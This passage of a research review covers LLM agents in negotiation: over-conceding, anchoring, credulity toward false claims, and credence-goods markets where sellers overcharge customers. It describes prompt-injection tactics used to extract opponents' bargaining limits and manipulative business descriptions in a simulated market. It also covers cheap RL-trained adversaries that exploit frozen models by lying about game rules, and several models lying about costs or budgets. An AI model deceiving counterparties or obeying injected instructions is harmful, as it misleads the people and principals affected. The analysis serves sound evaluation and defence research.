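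Buyers with larger budgets also won smaller discounts. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower for the largest budgets than for the smallest, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to buyers accepting any price within their budget. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can buy within budget only at a discount. Paying more than the retail price is better evidence that a buyer conceded too much, since no budget required it.

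### Opening offers and anchoring

People in negotiations are often pulled towards a number mentioned early, such as the first offer, an effect called anchoring. Bianchi and colleagues found it in earlier models, and Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the test with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model played 100 games against a copy of itself. The seller's cost was a random number between 20 and 40, and the buyer's limit was between 60 and 80.

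The researchers converted each price to a scale on which 0 was the seller's cost and 1 was the buyer's limit. On this scale, the first offer strongly predicted the final price. The rank correlation between the two was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would mean that ranking the games by first offer and by final price gives the same order.

These correlations probably overstate the effect of the first offer. Suppose every seller opened at 55 and every pair settled at 50. In a game with a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, the two prices convert to 0.875 and 0.75. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they convert to 0.375 and 0.25. The converted prices rise and fall together even though the opening offer is always 55, so the correlation doesn't show how a different opening would have changed the settlement.

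Ríos and colleagues found that sellers with very different costs tended to open at the same few multiples of five, and especially often at 50. An opponent could exploit this habit, since a seller that opens at 50 whatever its cost is easy to predict. But the final prices were close to the first offers. With an average seller cost of 30 and an average buyer limit of 70, a price of 50 splits the surplus evenly, so a buyer that accepts it has not done especially badly. The seller may have lost more by never asking for a higher price.

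A better test of anchoring would have an adversary choose its opening offers and measure how much they move the target's final price. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?* comes closer by using adversarial opponents, and finds that models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. The models played auctions, markets and public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay towards something that benefits everyone. The results from auctions and markets are more convincing, because a player who pays more than the equilibrium amount towards a public good may be generous.

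### Comparisons with people

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with people who had negotiated the sale of the same imaginary house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000. Each model played 100 games against itself. The table shows the median prices and the share of the surplus that a seller keeps at each price.

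| Players | Median price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | 0% |

Sellers played by three of the models often revealed the lowest price they would accept early on, although they had been instructed not to. The prices were almost the same when the players could exchange only numbers, so the buyers' arguments can't have been the main reason the sellers conceded.

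Shah and colleagues conclude that the buyers, who opened at $225,000, failed to work out how much room there was to bargain. But the prompts they published for later versions of the game give the buyer a "target price" of $225,000, which is also the seller's secret limit. If the main experiment used the same target, the buyers were following instructions and had an advantage that an ordinary buyer wouldn't have. The sellers still conceded too much, because nothing forced them to accept the buyer's target.

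In these later versions, the researchers varied each side's alternatives and how urgently it needed a deal. When the buyer had other houses to choose from and was in no hurry, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini both settled at a median of $235,000, the most the buyer could pay. When the seller was in the stronger position, GPT-4o-mini settled at $225,000, the least the seller would accept. A strong position did little to prevent a player from accepting the worst price it could. The results also depended heavily on incidental details. Without a description of the house and its neighbourhood, o4-mini's price when the buyer was in the stronger position fell from $235,000 to $225,000.

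Shah and colleagues also claim that better models don't negotiate better, but they tested only four small models from one company, which is too few to show this. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business-school cases, reports that frontier agents negotiate as well as MBA students. It draws on 167 human sessions at a leading business school and more than 25,000 negotiations between agents.

An agent that bargains as well as people may still concede more than it needs to. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several frontier language models and programs that used statistics to choose their offers. The language models earned about as much as the people but traded more conservatively. The statistical programs earned the most by making aggressive proposals, many of which the other players rejected.

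### Quick concessions and failed deals

Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament in which the most accommodating buyer got the smallest share of the surplus and also made the fewest deals, although a buyer that concedes quickly might be expected to make more deals in return for paying more. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and o3 each played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over 600 items, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds.

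As a seller, the most successful model opened far above its cost and then lowered its price gradually. It had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. Bergemann and colleagues explain this as a way for the seller to find out what each buyer will pay, since it can keep lowering its price until the buyer accepts. A buyer that concedes at once shows the seller how much it is willing to spend. It may also lose deals because it soon has nothing left to offer, while the seller has learned to expect further large concessions.

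The tournament included only five models, which also vary in many other ways, so it can't show that the pace of concession caused these differences. But the prompts advised every model to open aggressively and concede slowly, so the weak buyer didn't fail for lack of advice. Weaker models did better on expensive items, where the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits was wide enough to allow a deal despite poor bargaining.

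In December 2026, Yale promoted an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). This is almost certainly the study that Bergemann and colleagues, most of whom work at Yale, had published in April. The five models date from 2025 and were well behind the best available models by the time of the announcement.

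In a negotiation competition described by MIT Sloan, aggressive agents sometimes won better terms but failed to reach agreement more often. People from more than 40 countries wrote the agents' prompts, and the agents took part in over 180,000 negotiations. Bergemann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained small Qwen3 models. Imitating transcripts of good bargaining roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning then recovered many of the lost deals but gave up some of the extra surplus.

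### When a stronger model faces a weaker one

A weak negotiator tends to lose to a strong one even if the strong one isn't looking for specific weaknesses. *The Automated but Risky Game* estimates the loss by taking a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 and replacing one of them with GPT-3.5. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount rose from 6.11% to 17.35%, and the seller took in 14.13% less money. GPT-3.5 lost less as the buyer, paying only 2.09% more. These averages cover just 39 cases and give most weight to expensive items such as houses.

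Agents using a smaller model also got worse prices when they traded real goods. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes Project Deal, an experiment in which Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of their owners. Anthropic ran the market four times, with some agents using the larger model, Opus, and others the smaller one, Haiku. Across 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus sellers received $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with an Opus seller and $38 with a Haiku seller.

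Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, found that the choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than its instructions did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) likewise found that in supply-chain bargaining, more capable models secured more of the possible surplus and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse than no deal.

These experiments show that weaker models concede more, but they don't measure how much a frontier model concedes unnecessarily. To measure that, researchers need to know what the same opponent would have accepted from a better negotiator.

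### A buyer trained to hold out

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, researchers trained Qwen3-30B as a buyer against a frozen copy of the same model as the seller. They used 802 real products from Amazon for training and 128 others for testing. Each side could send up to six messages, and software prevented the seller from agreeing to a price below its cost.

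The buyer's reward for a deal was its share of the surplus. If the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, any deal earned a negative reward, while walking away earned 0. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a reward of −1. Unlike the reward that Bergemann and colleagues used, this one gave the buyer a reason to refuse a bad deal.

Training lasted 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open much lower. By round 20 its offers were so low that many negotiations failed, and its average reward stopped rising. It then opened a little higher and made more deals. After round 30 it began lowering its opening offers again, but this time its deal rate stayed around 90%.

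The researchers attribute this last improvement to better persuasion. The trained buyer did learn to use pressure. For example, it falsely told the cologne seller that it could go no higher than $30. But it also had thousands of chances to learn which sequences of offers this seller would accept. Having the trained buyer make the same offers without messages would help separate the two explanations.

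On the test products, the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus on the deals it closed, up from 24% before training. GPT-5.4 with a high level of reasoning took 44%. Both closed deals in about 92% of negotiations, so the trained buyer got better prices without closing fewer deals. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 still took 43% of the surplus but closed only 84% of deals, which suggests that reasoning helped it reach agreement more than it improved the price.

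A share of 44% can't be judged only by how close it is to an even split, because the trained buyer's result shows that this seller would have accepted much less. The result also shows how easily the seller could be exploited, since the same frozen model kept 76% of the surplus on its deals with the untrained buyer and 16% with the trained one.

The trained buyer had an advantage, however, because it had practised against this seller, so the researchers also tested it against GPT-5.4, a seller it had not faced before. It took an average of 41% of the surplus, compared with 18% for GPT-5.4 as the buyer. The trained buyer reached a deal in 75% of negotiations and GPT-5.4 in 91%, and the averages appear to count failed negotiations as zero. On closed deals alone, the shares would be about 54% and 20%.

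This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 concedes too much as a buyer. A much smaller model that had never trained against this seller earned 23 percentage points more of the surplus per negotiation, even with its failures included. The prompt also told both buyers to spend as little as possible, not just to stay within the budget.

### Begging, insults and stubbornness

The researchers then gave the Qwen3-30B seller one of three personas. One begged for a better price in sad and desperate language, one insulted and threatened the buyer, and one refused almost every offer. The table compares GPT-5.4 with the trained buyer.

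| Seller | GPT-5.4's deal rate | GPT-5.4's share of the surplus | Trained buyer's deal rate | Trained buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 44% | 92% | 84% |
| Begging | 89% | 42% | 77% | 70% |
| Insulting | 64% | 14% | 73% | 50% |
| Unyielding | 7% | 2% | 40% | 13% |

The shares for the ordinary seller cover only closed deals, but most of the other shares seem to count failed negotiations as zeros. For GPT-5.4, the paper's appendix gives shares of 24% against the insulting seller and 3% against the unyielding one, while the main text gives 14% and 2%.

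Three reasoning models, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1, concede too much whether or not the seller begs. The researchers attribute general-purpose models' low shares against the begging seller to "artificial empathy", but GPT-5.4 took 42% from this seller and 44% from the ordinary one, so begging can explain very little of its low share. If the 42% includes failed negotiations, GPT-5.4's share of the deals it closed with the begging seller was about 47%, slightly more than it took from the ordinary one. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each took only about three percentage points less from the begging seller than from the ordinary one.

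This differs from the 20% gain that Bianchi and colleagues found against GPT-4. Newer models may be harder to sway with a sad story, but the experiments used different games, and a small model played the begging seller, so a more skilful one might do better.

The insulting seller had a larger effect, partly because more negotiations failed. If the appendix's figure of 24% counts failed negotiations as zero, GPT-5.4 took about 37% of the surplus on the deals it closed, and most of its loss came from closing fewer deals. If the main text's figure is correct and also includes failures, GPT-5.4 took only about 22% of the surplus on closed deals, which would mean it also conceded much more on price.

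The results against the unyielding seller provide almost no evidence about conceding too much. GPT-5.4 closed under 7% of deals, so its average share would be close to zero whatever prices it agreed to. A seller that refuses nearly every offer lowers any buyer's share, and this one lowered the trained buyer's too. The trained buyer earned more than GPT-5.4 mainly because it found an acceptable price more often.

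Weaker buyers made worse concessions when the seller was hostile or stubborn. Untrained Qwen3-30B offered more than its budget in 10% of negotiations with the ordinary seller, 19% with the insulting seller and 37% with the unyielding one. For Llama 3.3, the figures were 16%, 37% and 52%. Both models went over budget less often with the begging seller than with the ordinary one, at 8% for Qwen and 10% for Llama. GPT-5.4 never offered more than its budget to any of the four sellers.

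## Trusting what the other side says

The trained buyer that got a bottle of cologne for $30 told the seller it could go no higher, although its budget was $56. The seller had no way to check. A model in the seller's place might *believe* that the buyer has only $30. It might *act on the claim to its own disadvantage*, by agreeing to a price it would otherwise have refused. Or it might *treat the other side's text as an instruction*, for example by revealing its own limit because the buyer tells it to. A made-up rule, such as the one a model accepted in Piche and colleagues' coin-dividing game, Trust-and-Split, is a claim about the game, not an instruction.

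Careful negotiators give little weight to self-serving claims, because a seller with low costs has as much reason to claim high costs as a seller who really has them. But a buyer that never believes such claims will miss deals with sellers whose costs are high, so belief alone is not a mistake. To show that an adversary can exploit a model's trust, an experiment has to compare the model's results with and without the false claim.

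### Haggling over groceries

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, two copies of the same model haggled over groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. They had up to six rounds, and in each one both players sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal could always benefit both.

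The researchers varied which limits each player knew. Either both players knew both limits, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. A player who didn't know the other's limit was given a range for it. For rice, the range was $1.20 to $2.10 for the seller's limit and $2.10 to $3.00 for the buyer's. Five models each played 320 negotiations, 80 in each condition.

GPT-5.2 was then given each conversation and both limits, and rated the informed player's honesty and the uninformed player's credulity from 0 to 4. An honesty score of 0 meant an outright lie, 1 a misleading claim, and 2 keeping quiet without misleading. A credulity score of 2 meant the player weighed claims critically, and 3 meant it tended to accept them unchallenged.

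The table covers the two conditions in which only one player knew both limits. The ratings are averages over these two conditions.

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share of the surplus | Uninformed seller's share of the surplus | Informed player's honesty | Uninformed player's credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
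| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

The informed players regularly misled their opponents, and the uninformed ones were mildly credulous. Yet the uninformed player got the better price in every case. When both players knew both limits, buyers took between 50% and 56% of the surplus, so buyers did better when they did not know the seller's limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two most credulous models and also got the best price as an uninformed buyer.

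In one passage, the researchers write that credulous, uninformed players made concessions that moved the price against them, but the paper's tables, abstract and conclusion all indicate the opposite.

The ratings have limits too. The credulity scale measures toughness as well as trust, since a low score can mean that a player ruthlessly pursued its own interest and a high score that it helped its opponent at its own expense. On the honesty scale, ordinary haggling, such as calling a high price "fair", can count as misleading. When neither player knew the other's limit, the four commercial models' credulity scores fell to between 1.4 and 1.9. The models may have been more sceptical, but the drop could also come from a change in the judge's prompt, which asked for four ratings at once.

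One negotiation over a loaf of bread shows how hard it is to tell whether a lie affected the price. Neither player knew the other's limit. The seller, Claude Opus 4.7, said it couldn't go below $2.30, although its real limit was $1.32. The buyer paid $2.30, which gave the seller 74% of the surplus, compared with an average of 46% for Opus sellers in this condition. But the buyer had already mentioned that it could get bread elsewhere for under $2.65, which nearly revealed its own limit of $2.64. That remark, rather than the lie, may explain the seller's high share.

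### Why the informed player should have won

If a seller with a minimum of $1.00 knows that the buyer's maximum is $2.00, it can insist on $1.99, and a buyer that refuses gets nothing. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's minimum can't safely insist on $1.01, because the seller might be unable to accept. Standard bargaining theory therefore predicts that the informed player will take most of the surplus.

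*Used Car Salesbots?* attributes the opposite result to anchoring, in which informed players conceded towards their opponents' opening offers. The rules may also have contributed. Both players named prices at the same time, so neither could make a final offer that the other had to accept or reject. The prompts also gave uninformed players the range of the other side's limit, but did not mention that the other side knew the uninformed player's limit. An uninformed buyer could therefore think its limit was secret, which would give it more reason to hold out.

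Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) found results closer to the theory in *Who Should Know What?* when one player could make a final offer. In their shortest game, one player named a price and the other accepted or rejected it. When the seller made the offer and only the seller knew both players' price limits, all ten models earned more as sellers than when both players knew only that a profitable price existed. When the buyer made the offer, nine of the ten earned the same or less as sellers with the extra knowledge. Knowing the other side's limit helps most when a player can use it to set the price.

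Informed players also gained in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. In all four models that Erdogan and colleagues tested this way, the sellers' share of the gains rose when only the sellers knew the exact values and costs, and fell when only the buyers knew them. The players couldn't send messages, so the informed players can't have gained by lying.

The grocery experiment shows that an informed player can mislead a credulous opponent and still get the worse price. The informed player made the clearer mistake by conceding most of the surplus even though it knew how much the other side could pay. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ignorance generally helps a negotiator.

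### Training a seller to profit

The untrained models lied without much success, so *Used Car Salesbots?* tested whether training would change this. The study trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its written reasoning switched off. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and nothing in it encouraged lying. The study used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which differ in how they limit each change to the model.

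Training the buyer against a frozen seller lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus with either GRPO or CISPO. Training the seller against a frozen buyer raised it by 35% with GRPO and 47% with CISPO. The trained player's honesty rating fell each time, by about 0.35 points for the buyer and by 0.44 and 0.72 for the two sellers.

The CISPO seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The frozen buyer went from gaining an average of 63% of the surplus to losing 3%, so it would have done better to refuse every deal. The seller's average gain rose by only 18 percentage points, partly because its deal rate fell by 28 points. As in Piche and colleagues' coin game, the adversary gained much less than the target lost.

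This is strong evidence that a trained seller can exploit this buyer, but weak evidence that the seller did so by winning the buyer's trust. The prompt gave the buyer its limit, so the buyer could tell that a price was too high without checking the seller's claims. The buyer's credulity rating also hardly changed against the CISPO seller, although it rose by 0.46 against the GRPO seller, which did less damage.

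The researchers also trained one model to play both roles against itself, which changed its offers much more than its language. In one negotiation over salt, the trained players exchanged bland remarks about finding a fair price. But the seller opened at $7.00, and the buyer paid $6.50 in the next round, above its limit of $6.17.

Training both sides together to seek profit favoured sellers and led to fewer deals. When only the buyer knew both limits, the two players' combined share of the available surplus fell from 90% to 83% after CISPO training.

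Training also made the buyer slightly more credulous when neither side knew the other's limit. This happened in about ten separate runs, but the change was only 0.11 to 0.12 points. In the CISPO tests, the frozen seller's honesty rating fell by about as much, although the seller had not changed. Differences this small may reflect how the conversations went rather than how trusting the buyer had become.

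A model can accept a losing price even after working out that it should refuse. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 was a buyer with a limit of $41.40 and accepted an offer of $55, although it had calculated a loss of $13.60 in its private explanation and concluded that it should reject the offer. Across 270 negotiations, the model tried to accept a loss-making offer 13 times, and the software blocked all 13 deals. In 11 of these cases, the model had concluded in its explanation that it should refuse, so misplaced trust can't explain those mistakes.

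### A false claim that the buyer believed

Erdogan and colleagues also describe a negotiation in which a false claim clearly affected what the buyer believed. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, GPT-5.1, would pay up to 26.6. Each knew only its own figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost and asked for 34. In its private explanation, the seller had correctly calculated that 25 would give it a profit of 2.6.

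The buyer then reasoned that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25 and raised its offer to 26, conceding more than half of the 1.6 it had left to give. The seller again said the offer was below its cost and rejected it, although accepting would have earned it a profit of 3.6. The negotiation ended without a deal.

The buyer believed the seller's false claim and may have raised its offer because of it, but the claim earned the seller nothing. The buyer was running out of turns, so it might have raised its offer anyway. The researchers caution that the example doesn't establish that the claim persuaded the buyer or that the seller meant to deceive it. Repeating the negotiation without the false claim would help show whether it persuaded the buyer.

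Models sometimes challenge a claim that they can check. In one game, two copies of GPT-5.1 exchanged goods, and each knew exactly how much the other valued them. One called its counteroffer "more balanced" although the offer raised its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other objected, and they reached a more even agreement. In another negotiation, Gemini disputed GPT-5.1's claim that no beneficial trade existed and secured the best trade available. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often models catch a false claim.

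### Sellers that know what the customer needs

A car owner often can't tell whether a repair was necessary, even after paying for it. Economists call such services credence goods, and buyers rely on the seller's honesty even if the seller makes no explicit claim. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated these markets with four sellers and four customers, all played by GPT-5.1.

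Each customer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the seller could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and fixed only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and fixed both kinds. A customer gained 10 if the problem was fixed and 1.6 by staying away. Sellers posted a price for each treatment. In the basic version, they could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one.

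A customer who always gets the cheap treatment but pays the higher price *p* receives 10 half the time, for an average payoff of 5 − *p*. Visiting such a seller is worthwhile only if *p* is at most 3.4. When customers met the sellers only once, they mostly stayed away, which was sensible because prices were high and most sellers planned to cheat unless they were prompted to care about fairness or the total payoff.

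Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers began to visit. Sellers prompted to maximise their own income kept cheating almost every time, while their higher price settled at roughly 4 to 6. When customers could recognise the sellers they had visited before, the four customers in a market earned a total of $55, less than their security level of $102, which they would have earned by always staying away. Low prices had drawn them in, and they failed to use what they had learned about individual sellers.

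When customers couldn't tell the sellers apart, they earned $160. This figure is hard to reconcile with the near-universal cheating that Erlei and Meub also report, because a customer who paid the average price and was cheated on every visit would expect to earn only about $1 a visit. When the sellers had no stated objective, customers earned $184 if they could tell them apart and $103 if they couldn't. The customers' losses therefore depended heavily on the sellers' instructions and the rules of the market.

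Erlei and Meub also tested a version in which sellers had to charge for the treatment they gave. A customer could then judge a seller's motives from its profit on each treatment. In single meetings, sellers with no stated objective typically charged 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. They made a profit of 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so they had a reason to give everyone the cheap one. All the customers visited them anyway, although a visit was worth only 5 − 4 = 1 to a customer if the seller gave everyone the cheap treatment.

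People do badly in these markets too. In an earlier experiment with human players and nearly the same rules, customers who could recognise sellers earned an average of 0.94 a round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. GPT-5.1 customers earned 0.87 a round with income-maximising sellers. But human sellers responded more to rules that protect customers. When customers could recognise sellers and verify the treatment, human sellers undertreated 36% of big problems, down from 73% without either safeguard. For GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective, the rate stayed above 99%.

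### Text that gives instructions

A language model reads its user's instructions and its opponent's messages as text in the same prompt. An opponent can exploit this by writing a message that looks like an instruction, a technique known as **prompt injection**. For example, a seller might use an embedded instruction to try to dictate the buyer's offer, whereas lying about its costs would still leave that decision to the buyer.

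The agent that claimed the most value for itself in the MIT competition mentioned earlier used this technique. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition, in which every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and negotiated over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. That agent used embedded instructions to make its opponents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressured them whenever they offered less than they had revealed they could.

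MIT Sloan Executive Education likewise reports, as one of the competition organiser's lessons, that some agents can be tricked into revealing their final offers early. This is more harmful than ordinary gullibility, because an opponent that knows an agent's final offer can hold out for it.

The competition also scored agents on their opponents' self-rated satisfaction. The agent with the embedded instructions ranked in the bottom 4% on this measure, which ruined its overall result. The opponents' dissatisfaction came too late to protect them, but it could matter if the same agents dealt with each other again.

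The agent with the best combined performance prepared at length before negotiating and had safeguards against opponents that tried to extract its strategy. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed. An agent can therefore protect its strategy and still make deals, although the safeguards may not have caused this agent's success.

Vaccaro and colleagues don't report how often the embedded instructions worked. The conditions of their competition also favoured this tactic. Participants could test and revise their prompts before the final round, and because every opponent ran on the same model, a trick that worked on one was likely to work on many.

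*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) compared different models as targets of manipulation. In its simulated market, built at Microsoft, some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. In the tests, a business added false or manipulative text to its public description. Some versions used ordinary persuasion, such as fake credentials, invented reviews or warnings about competitors. Others contained embedded instructions, in a basic and a more forceful form. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments the business received and compared this with the number it received when its description was honest.

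The results differed sharply between models:

- **Claude Sonnet 4.5** showed virtually no effect from any of the tactics.
- **GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash** resisted most of them, and the manipulative business typically averaged less than one payment. The exception was Gemini in the restaurant market, where the figure was 1.6 with the more forceful instructions.
- **GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B** were vulnerable to several tactics, and embedded instructions often sent all their payments to the manipulative business. Fake credentials and invented reviews also worked on the last two.

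A model that makes few payments to a manipulative business may not have resisted the manipulation. Qwen3-14B rarely paid the manipulative business, but it rarely managed to pay anyone. Evaluations of trust need to report completed purchases for the same reason that evaluations of bargaining need to report the deal rate.

The payment counts also show influence more clearly than harm, because a customer whose agent believes a fake award may still get the right meal at a good price. To measure the loss, researchers would have to compare what the customer received with the best alternative.

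The manipulative text was also the same for every model. These particular tactics failed against Sonnet 4.5, but an adversary that adapted its wording to Sonnet might do better. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates may not apply to the models of late 2026.

A business could also take advantage of the shopping agents without deceiving them. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases. Even Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted the false claims, always took the first proposal in some conditions. This doesn't hurt the customer if all the proposals are equally good, but a business that replies quickly could charge more and still win the sale, because the agent often doesn't wait for a better offer.

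## Opponents trained to beat a particular model

The buyer in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and the seller in *Used Car Salesbots?* were each trained against the frozen model they later beat. Wang and colleagues used the same method to find KataGo's weakness in handling rings of stones. A few researchers now use it to look for weaknesses in language models or to test defences.

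### Practising against a frozen model

The experimenters freeze the target and have the adversary play a batch of games against it. They then update the adversary with reinforcement learning, using its own points as the reward, and the updated adversary plays the next batch.

An adversary learns much more easily against a frozen target because it faces an ordinary single-player problem. When both players learn at once, a tactic that worked in one batch may fail in the next because the opponent has changed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) makes this point about Solly, a program that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. To estimate how exploitable Solly was, the researchers trained opponents against fixed versions of it, and small networks were enough.

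Companies usually deploy language models with fixed weights, so anyone who can run a copy or pay for access can practise against one. Training an adversary this way is the closest counterpart to the Go experiments. KataGo's adversary could query KataGo's network about any position and used it to predict replies, while an adversary for a language model usually sees only the target's messages and moves. But a language-model adversary can already read the rules and hold a conversation before training, whereas KataGo's started from a random network and needed weak early opponents to learn anything.

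### The rules of Trust-and-Split

Piche and colleagues designed a game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players do well only if they communicate honestly. In each of ten rounds, the players divide ten coins, and each privately receives a different hand (rock, paper or scissors). Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both state at the same time how many coins they want to keep.

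If the two requests add up to ten or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests, so two players who both ask for ten each get five. The game then shows both hands and both requests, so a player can discover a lie and respond to it in the next round.

Each player can expect to hold the winning hand half the time. If both tell the truth and the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins, each earns 100 points in half the rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 50. If both always ask for ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, an average of 27.5. A player who always asks for ten gets at least five coins whatever the opponent does, so 27.5 is also the security level.

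If one player always asks for ten and the other keeps cooperating, the greedy player averages 52.5 points a round and the cooperative one 25. The greedy player earns only 2.5 points a round more than it would through honest cooperation, but reduces the other player's average by 25.

A lie can make this worse. When the greedy player has the losing hand, it normally gets five coins worth 5 points, while the other player gets 50 points. If it lies to persuade the other player to ask for nothing, it gets ten coins worth 10 points and the other player gets 0.

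### A small model against much larger ones

Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 17 times as large, set to low reasoning effort. The adversary did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the target, and its points kept rising while the target's fell. If each step used 64 games, as the published settings suggest, the exploitation began after about 3,200 games.

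Sometimes the adversary misstated which hand wins. If it had scissors and the target had rock, it would say that scissors beats rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that the target should ask for fewer. The target, GPT-OSS-120B, accepted this, although it could have caught the lie by remembering the rules of rock-paper-scissors. A buyer who hears a false claim about a seller's costs has no such way to check it. In one conversation the researchers examined, GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic and did not consider whether its opponent might be deceiving it.

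The lies may not account for most of the adversary's success, because an opponent that asks for ten coins every round would also do well against a target that keeps cooperating. Comparing the adversary with a script that does this would show how much the training added. Training another adversary without messages would show how much the lies contributed.

An adversary trained against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model also set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it after about 150 steps. The adversary told the same lie about the hands. The researchers ran this experiment only once because of cost and limited access, but repeated the GPT-OSS-120B experiment three times.

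These attacks were cheap enough for an individual to afford. Each run took about 56 hours (2.3 days) on one GPU, and the GPT-5 nano run added about $300 in access fees. By comparison, the first adversary trained against KataGo took 20.4 GPU-days and the second took 2,223. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the newer experiments used a faster GPU and started from a model that someone else had already trained at great expense.

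The results are good evidence that these two models could be exploited in this game at low reasoning effort, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. More reasoning might well help a model detect a false claim about rock-paper-scissors, and nobody has reported repeating the attack at high effort. Even if a 7-billion-parameter adversary failed against a stronger target, the target might not be safe, because a larger adversary might find subtler lies.

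### Training a model to reciprocate

Training a model on the game might protect it from exploitation. Piche and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning, in which two copies of a model played each other and each learned to increase its own points. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all became greedy. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for every coin. Such players are hard to exploit, but they earn 27.5 points a round when they could earn 50. Rewarding both players for their joint total instead produced the cooperators that greedy opponents exploited so badly.

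They then turned to a method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, had developed for small neural networks. In reinforcement learning, a move's *advantage* is how much better a player does after it than it would on average. Piche and colleagues estimate this by comparing a player's later points with its average in other games that had the same hands. An ordinary update makes a move more likely in proportion to its advantage. Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage in round *t* with

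*A*¹ₜ + *βγ* · *A*²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ *γ*ᵗ⁻ᵏ*A*¹ₖ

where player 1 is the agent in training and player 2 is its opponent:

- *A*¹ₜ is the agent's own advantage in the current round, as in ordinary training.
- *A*²ₜ is the opponent's advantage in the current round. It is positive if the round left the opponent better off than usual.
- The sum adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. It is positive if the match has gone well for the agent.
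- *γ* is a number slightly below 1 that makes recent rounds count more.
- *β* sets the strength of the whole added term. At zero, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

The added term is a product, so its sign depends on both the history of the match and how the opponent is doing now.

| The match so far, for the agent | The current round, for the opponent | Effect on the agent's current move |
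|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | More likely |
| Good | Bad | Less likely |
| Bad | Good | Less likely |
| Bad | Bad | More likely |

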